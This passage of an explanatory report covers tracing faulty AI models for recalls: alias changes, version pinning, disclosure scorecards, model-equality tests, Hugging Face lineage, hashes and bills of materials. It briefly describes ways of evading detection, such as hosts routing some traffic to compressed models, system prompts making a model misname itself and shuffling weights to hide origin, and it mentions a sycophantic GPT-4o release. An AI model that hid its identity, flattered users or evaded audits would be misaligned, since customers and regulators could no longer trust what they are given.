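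On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name deepseek-chat to an eleventh model, V4 Flash, and said it would discontinue the name in three months. Requests for deepseek-chat stopped working on 24 July, according to *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)*, an entry in an online directory.

V3.1-Terminus was in service for seven of the 707 days in the table. If it had been faulty, a customer who used deepseek-chat steadily throughout and searched its records for that name would find about 100 answers for each one from the faulty model. If the records also have dates, the customer can use the change log to narrow the search to 22–29 September 2025. The log doesn't include the hour of each switch, so the customer couldn't be sure which model produced the answers from the first and last days.

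This works only for changes that DeepSeek recorded correctly. In the entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduces deepseek-reasoner as the name of the new R1 model, then tells customers to use the same name to call V3. But DeepSeek wasn't hiding its upgrades. It emailed developers about the move to V3.1 (DeepSeek, *Important Update*, 2025).

DeepSeek's newer names contain version numbers, which makes them look fixed. But deepseek-v4-flash meant a preview model from 24 April 2026, a retrained one from 31 July, and V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture, from 10 September. The model behind deepseek-v4-pro changed on 13 August, and the one behind deepseek-flash on 17 October. (A maker of medical software would have had to change the version in its UDI each time.)

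### How many programs use an alias

A customer can avoid this problem by pinning the version, which means using a snapshot's identifier (e.g. gpt-4o-2024-11-20) in its code instead of an alias (e.g. gpt-4o).

Many programmers don't do this. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic checker on 200 open-source projects and found unpinned models in 72 (36%). *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by much the same team, found them in 381 of 692 projects (55%). The two samples contain different projects, so the higher figure doesn't show that the practice is becoming more common.

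About 13% of the checker's warnings about pinning were false in the larger study's manual check. The checker reads one file at a time and can miss a setting in another file. But the affected projects had an average of 40 warnings each, so most of them probably did contain at least one unpinned call. Open-source projects may also differ from the software that banks and hospitals run. (The habit is hard to break. One of the corrected code examples in the 2026 paper requests gpt-4o, which the paper elsewhere gives as an example of an alias to avoid.)

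Pinning makes a faulty version easier to find but can delay the fix. If a developer discovers a fault in its June snapshot and moves the alias to a July one, customers who use the alias get the new version immediately. A customer who pinned the June snapshot knows which version it used, but will keep using it until someone changes the code or the developer withdraws the snapshot. It is probably safest to pin the version and make someone responsible for reading the developer's notices.

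### What developers disclose about their versions

Pinning also depends on the developer offering a fixed identifier and documenting that it is fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined what nine developers and seven inference hosts disclose about changes to their models. The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The study defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see, without a public notice that links it to a named version and a date.

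The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement of old models and safety tests, plus four for hosts. A single rater answered them using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then audited the evidence for each score but didn't score the companies independently, so another rater might have given some different scores. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them.

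| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers identifiers that contain a version or date | 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested | 0 |

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4.

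Even OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 would be hard to use in a recall, because it doesn't link its model names to the ones in the API. The report gives test results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. If a tester found a serious error in the results for gpt-5-thinking, a customer with perfect records of the snapshots it had used still couldn't tell from public documents whether the finding applied to those snapshots.

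Anthropic came closest to naming the tested snapshot. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it evaluated the final released version, although some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's fixed identifiers have had no date, so a customer can't tell from an identifier's form alone whether it refers to a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall seem to have had the same trouble, since they explain this naming scheme but elsewhere give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias.

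Employees who use a chatbot in their browser have even less information about which model version they are using. Seven of the developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. The chatbot and the API can run different versions. When DeepSeek updated V4 Flash in its API on 31 July 2026, it left the models in its app and on its website unchanged.

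The zero in the last row of the table means that customers have to trust the provider about the model name returned with each answer, which is the best record most of them can keep. No public mechanism confirms that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name match the ones in the safety report. In an ordinary recall, customers can reasonably rely on the name because a developer has little reason to mislabel its own snapshots, but a regulator checking a safety claim would need stronger evidence.

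The scorecard measures only public disclosure, so a large customer may get better information under its contract. DeepSeek's log has entries up to mid-November 2026, three months after the study. The log lists a dated version name for the October release, V4.1-Flash-1017, but DeepSeek tells customers to request it as deepseek-flash.

### The same model on different hosts

A host may keep offering a model for months after its developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. If Anthropic had discovered a fault in May and checked only its own API, it would have found no one using the model. Cohere withdrew its model command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months.

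The same name can also refer to different deployments. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API doesn't. The filter could therefore cause a fault that only Azure customers have, or protect them from one that affects OpenAI's customers.

Many hosts compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. This saves memory and money but slightly changes the model's answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the format for each model. It runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq runs the same model but doesn't disclose the format. If 4-bit compression were found to cause a fault, Together's customers could look up whether they were affected, but Groq's customers would have to ask the company.

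Hosts sometimes use more precise names than the developer does. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* puts the release date in the product's name, while DeepSeek sells that release as plain deepseek-v4-pro. When DeepSeek moved deepseek-chat from V3 to V3-0324, customers didn't have to change their code. GitHub (2025) had listed the two versions under separate names and asked its customers to switch when it retired the older one. Switching is less convenient, but a customer who changes the name in its code will probably have a record of when it did so.

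Hosts also differ in what they do with a retired name. Baseten's *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)* announces that all requests for the old model will return an error. Groq's documents describe requests for some older Llama models moving automatically to newer ones. An error could interrupt a customer's service, but the customer will notice it, whereas a redirect keeps the service running while the customer's code still names the old model.

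Replicate has the most reliable system of the seven. It identifies each version by its content hash and keeps old versions available through its API. A customer who saved the hash can later confirm that a version is bit-for-bit identical to the one they used. Replicate already does this commercially, so technical difficulty alone doesn't explain why such identifiers are missing elsewhere.

### Testing which model is answering

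A customer who doubts that a model matches its name can compare the model's answers with those of a trusted copy. The comparison has to allow for chance, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. In its standard form, the tester takes 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects about ten answers per prompt from the host and ten from the trusted copy. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It combines three averages:

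difference = matches between two trusted answers + matches between two host answers − 2 × matches between one of each

In an invented example, two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two host answers match at 14, and a trusted answer and a host answer match at 10. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives a difference of 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If all the answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times.

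The test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text.) In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven, including all four of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. At the 1% threshold they used, less than one such result would be expected by chance. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents.

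(Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that Together did not see the results before publication.)

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. On a set of programming problems, the measured difference in answers was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

A host could also try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a host that sent only some requests to a compressed model. When that share was 20%, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, the test usually missed the compressed version even when the host used it for every request. The 77.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to the hardest cases. Anthropic's routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet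 4 requests in its worst hour, so this test would probably have missed it too.

Cai and colleagues found simpler methods even less useful against compression:

- They asked models to identify themselves. The models usually knew their family name, but questions about their size or compression got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A host can also add a system prompt telling the model to give another name.
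- They trained programs to recognise a model's writing style. In earlier work this had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, but for a model and its compressed version the accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.
- They turned off random word choice and looked for identical answers. In 100 prompts to two models, the commercial services never exactly matched the researchers' own copies, because of differences in hardware and software.

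A much more sensitive method uses the probabilities the model calculates for each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times and check whether the average probabilities have changed by more than chance would explain. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

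They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints at the host Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 on 71 endpoints at Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. With random sampling turned off, the model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation can make it pick either one. Even a slight change to the weights will usually break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

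The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They record 50 replies to each of five prompts, and later collect three new replies to each. A prompt with two equally likely replies will get the same reply three times in a row a quarter of the time, so relying on one prompt would cause many false alarms. If the replies are independent, the chance that all five prompts do this is about one in 1,000.

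This table compares the methods on small, deliberate changes to open-weight models. The accuracy score is the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparing whole answers, as Gao and colleagues do | $146 | 0.67 |
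| Tied prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

(The figures for tied prompts come from a later experiment with more models, so small differences between the scores mean little.)

The researchers then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days using tied prompts, and found lasting changes in eight. One of them matched an entry in Together AI's change log. On 29 January 2026, Together had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. A customer who had pinned version 0.3 would have been using another model from that day on. The researchers had no such direct confirmation for the other seven changes, so some may have been changes in hardware or settings. The method also doesn't cover every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found usable prompts on at most 78%.

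Continuous monitoring can show when something changed, but only if the change happened after monitoring began. A business that learns in December about a fault in June can't go back and run new tests on the June model, but it might be able to test the answers it saved. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The tester generates about 100 answers to the same prompt on a trusted copy and checks where the host's answer ranks among them in probability. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. In principle, this would work on old answers if the business had kept the prompts and settings and could obtain the model's weights. Only the developer could run the test for a closed model such as Claude.

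Some resellers may not be serving the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Customers of such a service could find a faulty GPT-5 snapshot in their records without ever having used it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a cheap test for substitution on 16 models, including cases where the reseller mixes answers from the real model and a substitute.

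Special hardware could provide much stronger evidence than any of these tests. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and let the customer verify which software and weights are inside. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on one chip, it reduced output by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how hosts work. But the host has to install and offer the system, and someone has to publish hashes of the genuine weights for comparison.

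Testing may also breach the provider's terms. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine developers restrict independent tests. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The other five rely on broader clauses about competing products, which might not apply to a bank checking its own supplier. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among the reasons reported in the press. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith tests for research, auditing or governance.

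### Three triggers for disclosing a change

Customers would have less to work out for themselves if providers had to announce changes. Current rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific, though regulators would still have to set the thresholds.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
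|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search system, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Record the change publicly within a fixed time |

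The component trigger could have helped Claude's users on 29 August 2025, when complaints jumped and nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine routing change. If Anthropic had published the change, customers could have compared its date with their own records. Anthropic could have done this without knowing about the bug.

The same trigger would not have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o, because the list of components doesn't include the weights. The capability trigger might also have missed it, since the model hadn't become more dangerous in the usual sense and its test scores looked good. The drift trigger would have had the best chance of catching it, but only if in some of the prompts a user wanted approval for a bad idea.

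The main objection to the first two triggers is that providers would tune their models to the tests. A provider that knew the prompts could keep the answers to them steady while the model's other behavior changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret questions, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

The component trigger doesn't depend on a test score, so there is nothing to tune. But a provider could leave out an entry, and customers would have trouble proving it. A provider that adjusts its routing every day could also fill the log with changes that no one reads. To be useful in a recall, each entry would need the snapshot's identifier and the exact time, in a form that a customer's software can match against its own records.

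## Downloaded and fine-tuned models: who built on what

A company that fine-tunes a model usually gives the result a new name, and its customers may never learn the old one. If the base model later proves faulty, someone has to work out which models were built on it. The base model's developer can look this up if the fine-tuning ran on the developer's own service, but it has no such record if the company downloaded the weights and trained them on its own machines.

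### Fine-tuning on the developer's service

When OpenAI opened its chat models to fine-tuning in 2023, it gave the derived models names with several parts. An invented company called Acme might have a model with this name:

`ft:gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18:acme:support:a1b2c3`

The prefix marks a fine-tuned model. The rest of the name gives, in order, the base snapshot, the customer's organisation, a label the customer chose, and a code for this particular model. For tracing, this is about as good as the UDI on an implant, since the base snapshot works like a lot number and the final code like a serial number. If that snapshot proved faulty, OpenAI could search its accounts for it and find every model derived from it and the owner of each. Acme could search its own request records in the same way.

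Withdrawing a base model does not necessarily withdraw the models that customers fine-tuned from it. In November 2023 OpenAI announced the retirement of the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Customers could keep using models they had already fine-tuned from it, but couldn't make new ones. This is convenient when the base is only old, but when it is faulty, the developer has to deal with the derived models separately. A count of customers still using the base snapshot would miss those who use only a fine-tuned model.

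Correcting a derived model also takes more work. The developer can't just swap in a corrected base model, because the fine-tuning adjusted the old weights and the same adjustments may have different effects on the new ones. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base and test the result. This requires the customer's original training examples, so a customer who has deleted them must collect new ones or do without the fine-tuned model.

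### Family trees on Hugging Face

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, with over two million. An uploader can add a tag that links the new model to its base. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found this tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Many of the others may have been trained from scratch and have no base, but you can't tell from a missing tag whether a model has no base or the uploader didn't name it.

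Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the declared links among 1.86 million models to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 146 derived models over five generations. Eighteen come directly from IBM's model, of which thirteen are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned models. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned models. If the uploaders of those two had not declared the link to IBM's model, a search starting from it would have found 16 derived models instead of 146.

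A search for a model's descendants needs an unbroken chain of tags, so it misses a larger share of them at each generation. Even if 70% of uploaders name the model they started from, the search finds 70% of the first generation, 49% of the second and 34% of the third.

The trees also leave out some relationships that could matter in a recall. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are two sizes of the same Chinese model, but Laufer and colleagues put them in separate families because neither started from the other's weights. A fault in training data used for both sizes could affect both families. Tags would rarely help find such a fault, since only 7.1% of the models in the *Permissive-Washing* count declare their training data.

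Tracing can also miss models trained on another model's answers. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators looked up each model's base by hand in its documentation, repository or paper. They were told to count a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights. A model trained only on another's answers therefore doesn't count as derived from it, although it may have learned some of the same behaviour.

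Estimates conflict on how many models have any documentation. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no model card, the page where an uploader describes a model. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67%, but the shortest had only eleven characters, so the two groups may have counted different things. Popular models are much more likely to have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, though the quality was very uneven.

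Models further down the tree have less documentation, although that is where it would be most useful in a recall. A derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Licences show how easily people drop conditions when they pass a model on. Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, 15% had different licences. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the licence. When Gemma's descendants had another licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires anyone to pass on the Gemma licence. A developer's licence could require people to pass on recall notices, but many uploaders would probably drop that condition too.

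These studies cover only published models. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own use has no reason to upload the result, and the original model's developer may never learn that it exists.

### What producers and users do

For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who release models and people who use them. They identified the contributors behind 505,277 language models on Hugging Face, invited 697 of these contributors and got answers from 50. They also surveyed 95 users, whom they found through GitHub applications that load models from Hugging Face.

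| | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Trace lineage beyond the immediate parent | 27.9% | 31.4% |
| Obstacle: creators didn't document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Obstacle: information scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Check the base model through tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Check it by a manual audit or by inspecting the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| Put hidden upstream models among their top three risks | 16.0% | 6.3% |

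The samples are small, and some people evidently skipped the question about tracing, since no whole number out of 50 gives 27.9% but 12 out of 43 does. If 43 producers answered it, the true share could be anywhere from about one in six to more than four in ten, even if the sample was random. The samples probably weren't random, since only about one in fourteen of the invited producers and one in twenty of the invited users replied. People who care about documentation may also be more willing to take a twenty-minute survey about it.

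The last row of the table is the most worrying for recalls. Nearly half the users said undocumented base models made tracing difficult, but very few considered hidden upstream models a major risk. They worried more about models performing worse than advertised, a problem they would notice without a recall.

The survey also asked what people do when they suspect that a base model has a bias or security flaw. Producers tended to trace what depended on the model and assess the impact, while users put more weight on containing the problem, correcting it or switching to another model. Both groups relied more on testing how their own models behaved than on following the lineage systematically. One producer's answer was "run targeted evaluations on my model".

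Testing can find a fault even when the documentation is wrong, but someone must have a reason to test. A producer who has fine-tuned a model without knowing that it descends from a faulty one may read the recall notice and ignore it.

Haste seems to explain most of the missing documentation. Of the producers who answered, 64% said that deadlines often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while only 10% said that proprietary details of the base model did. These answers may understate secrecy, because a company that wants to hide its base model is unlikely to tell researchers so.

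### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Anysphere had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found this out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and lets its owner read it. One request contained the model's identifier in plain text: `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. The first part clearly means Kimi K2.5, "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, and 0317 looks like a date. This internal name was much more useful for tracing the model than the product name.

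Cursor then confirmed the base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), an executive, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports it as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity.)

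Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor first continued its basic training on a large amount of data, mostly code, in three phases. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model to work as a programming agent, and added layers that guess several tokens ahead to make the model run faster. The report doesn't show whether a fault in Kimi would survive in Composer 2, but anyone who reads it would know to check Composer 2 for that fault.

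Suppose Moonshot had announced a serious fault in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 came out. A bank whose programmers used Cursor would have searched its records for Kimi and found nothing. Cursor could have warned the bank, but only by revealing the base model it had left out of the Composer 2 announcement.

Fynn's method worked because Cursor gave the model a descriptive name. If its engineers had called the model `c2-0317`, the proxy would have shown nothing useful. Outsiders couldn't have compared the weights with Kimi's either, because Composer 2 is proprietary and they have no copy of it.

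### How long it would take to replace a model

Composer 2 is one of the cases in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They object largely to the models' origin, but anyone tracing a technical defect would face the same difficulties.

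Free model downloads leave no invoices. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Yet Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. An implant maker can start a recall from its sales records, but Alibaba has no sales record for Airbnb.

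DoorDash was able to tell the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that this count includes only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. A recall that relied on the count could miss a cheaper model that answers questions about allergies, where a mistake could do serious harm.

News coverage has exaggerated how long removal would take. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning that removing established Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the committees apply those figures to earlier technology such as Huawei's network equipment, and write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in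 a larger system, and almost no time for most of its other uses.

DoorDash had a reason to make switching sound easy, since Congress was questioning its choice of models, but the range is believable. A program that sends text to a model and displays the answer may need only a new model name. A larger system may need more work, because engineers may have adjusted it to suit one model's strengths and mistakes.

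If Airbnb needed six months to replace its assistant, the old model would handle another 14.6 million exchanges in the meantime. (Airbnb has given no such estimate.) For a serious fault, the company would need a temporary measure such as a filter or a human check.

### Names, revision codes and hashes

On Hugging Face, a model's address is the account's name followed by the model's name, as in `acme/helper-7b`. Many programs download a model by this address alone, and companies may record nothing else.

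The address is a weak identifier because the owner can replace the files behind it at any time, and someone else may be able to take over the name. In 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed that when a user deleted a Hugging Face account, another person could register the same account name and publish a different model at the old address. Programs that still used the address would then download the new model. The researchers used this to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. American medical device rules prevent this kind of confusion by forbidding companies to reuse a discontinued device's identifier for another device.

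A package address is more precise because it can include a revision code. Here is an invented one in the standard format for Hugging Face models:

`pkg:huggingface/acme/helper-7b@9b1f0c7e2d4a6b8c0e1f3a5d7c9b2e4f6a8d0c1e`

The long code after the @ sign identifies a revision, which is the exact state of all the files in the repository at one moment. The code changes when Acme uploads new weights, but also when it corrects a spelling mistake in the model card. Two revisions may therefore contain identical weights, and a recall notice has to list every revision that contains the faulty weights.

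A content hash of the weights file avoids this, since it depends only on that file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters and is designed to give similar files completely different codes. For example, the code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with `d7a8fbb307d7`, but the code for the same sentence with a full stop starts with `ef537f25c895`.

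Changing one of a model's billions of weights produces an unrelated hash, so a search for the faulty base model's hash will miss a fine-tuned version even if the two answer nearly every question the same way.

Fine-tuning doesn't always change the base file's hash. Many people fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights alone. If they store the adapter in a separate file, the base file is still on their server and its hash still matches. The hash no longer matches once they merge the adapter into the base. Hashing each layer separately could help in other cases, because some fine-tuning leaves whole layers unchanged.

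### Signatures and bills of materials

A hash shows that two files match, but not who published them. The developer can sign the model so that users can check this. The developer calculates the hash of every file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a secret key. A user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If both checks succeed, the files are the ones the developer signed, wherever the user downloaded them.

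Signatures could also help a recall notice reach people who run unmodified copies. The developer could publish a list of withdrawn signatures, and software could check the list before loading a model and refuse to load a faulty one. This works only if the software includes the check and it stays switched on. The check also fails for fine-tuned models, because their weights no longer match the original signature. Whoever fine-tuned the model can sign the new version, but that signature identifies only them.

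An AI bill of materials can preserve the connection. This is a list, in a form that software can read, of the components that went into an AI product. Acme's list might include these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Acme Support Assistant 3.2 |
| Model | acme/helper-7b, with its revision code |
| Hash of the model's weights | `4c81…` |
| Base model | example/base-7b, with its revision code |
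| Hash of the base model's weights | `e07a…` |
| Method | Fine-tuned on 4 May 2026 |

If the developer of base-7b announces that the weights with hash `e07a…` are faulty, Acme's customers can find that hash in the list, although it no longer matches any file in the product. The hash is there because Acme recorded it when it started the fine-tuning.

The House committees recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. Bills of materials are common for ordinary software, and package managers collect most of the information automatically, but Hugging Face relies on uploaders to type it in.

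The people who would have to write the lists are unenthusiastic. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of producers and 34.7% of users expected resistance if the AI profile of SPDX 3.0, a standard format for the lists, became mandatory. No producer chose a tool for generating the lists as a helpful improvement. One producer compared tracking every data source to trying to "count every grain of sand on a beach", and a user complained that most of the tools produced incomplete or invented entries.

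The complaint about sand is fair for training data, which may come from millions of web pages. But a recall of a base model needs only the two entries for the base. Whoever fine-tunes it has just downloaded the base model's file and can calculate its hash in minutes. Users in the survey did favour a rule that producers must disclose what their models depend on. A short list that most people complete would probably help find more faulty models than a full list that they avoid.

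Larger organisations can keep such records automatically. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which fine-tuned DeepSeek's V4 models for planning and scheduling problems, describes a registry that connects training, deployment and evaluation in an appendix of *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The appendix also covers confidence levels and registration after the fact, which any organisation would need if its engineers had started fine-tuning before it kept a register.

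### Working out the parent from the model itself

When nobody has recorded a model's base, its files may contain clues. Most models on Hugging Face come with a configuration file, which software needs to load the weights. The file for a chatbot called rockchatbot contains the line `"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"`, evidently the model its maker started from. But this field can also contain the name of a folder on somebody's computer, which wouldn't help an outsider identify the base.

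*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) uses configuration files to fill gaps in the records of 317,133 language models. More than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method (such as fine-tuning, compression or merging) were empty. The researchers noticed that people change the settings in typical ways when they adapt a model, such as removing general settings for text generation and adding ones for a particular task or form of compression. A program that learned these patterns to predict the missing entries was right 97.7% of the time for the type of model and 91.3% for its task.

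With the predictions, the number of chains in which every reuse method was known rose from 31,795 to 131,788. (The paper calls this an expansion of 75.9%. That is the share of the final total that is new, and the number of chains actually more than quadrupled.)

This would help a developer decide which derived models to examine first, since a compressed copy is probably closer to the faulty base than a heavily retrained one. The method wouldn't find an unknown parent, because it fills in how one model came from another only when the link is already on record. It also uses only the names of the settings, not their values, so it would miss the clue in rockchatbot's file.

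The weights are much better evidence. Before training starts, software sets a model's weights to random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, and an engineer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. If two models started from different random numbers, there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and keeps the units in the same order, so unit 17 in a derived model still resembles unit 17 in its base.

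A tester can turn this into a statistical test:

1. Measure how similar the units in the same positions are in the two models.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times, and count how often the similarity is at least as high as in the original order.

If this never happens, the models are almost certainly related, because two unrelated models would give such a result only once in 1,000 tests. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University ran such tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its units before publishing it, so the researchers developed a second test that first matches the units by how they respond to the same text. This test still works after shuffling but doesn't give an exact probability.

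A positive result shows that two models are related, but not whether one is the parent of the other or both come from a third. Laufer and colleagues mention earlier work in which models with larger weights tended to be nearer the top of a family tree, which is a clue at best. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes two algorithms for confirming a reported parent. The researchers evaluated them on family trees they had built themselves, so they knew the right answers. A tester needs partial access to the inner workings of the models, which a company that only subscribes to a product like Composer 2 is unlikely to have.

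Even an accurate test can produce mostly false matches in a library of two million models. Suppose that 500 models on Hugging Face come from a faulty base without declaring it, and that a test detects 95% of them but also flags one unrelated model in 1,000. It would find 475 of the 500 along with about 2,000 unrelated models, so only 19% of its matches would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, there would be about two false matches, and over 99% would be correct. A test on weights could plausibly reach that rate because it can use thousands of units per layer and many layers, but a test based on a few hundred answers probably couldn't.

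Outsiders can't run a weight test on models that companies keep on private servers, such as Airbnb's versions of Qwen. But the developer of a faulty model could publish the model's hashes and a ready-made test. Companies that heard about the recall could then check their own models without showing anyone the weights.

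## Whether a fine-tuned model still carries the defect

A recalled hip implant stays the same after surgery, apart from wear, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A company that learns its model descends from a faulty one therefore still has to find out whether its own model has the fault. The defect may have persisted, weakened or disappeared, and the fine-tuning may also have added a new one.

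### DeepSeek R1 and the models made from it

DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics or answers them with official slogans, even when it runs on a user's own machine. DeepSeek presumably intended this, but it is a defect for a company that builds a research assistant on R1.

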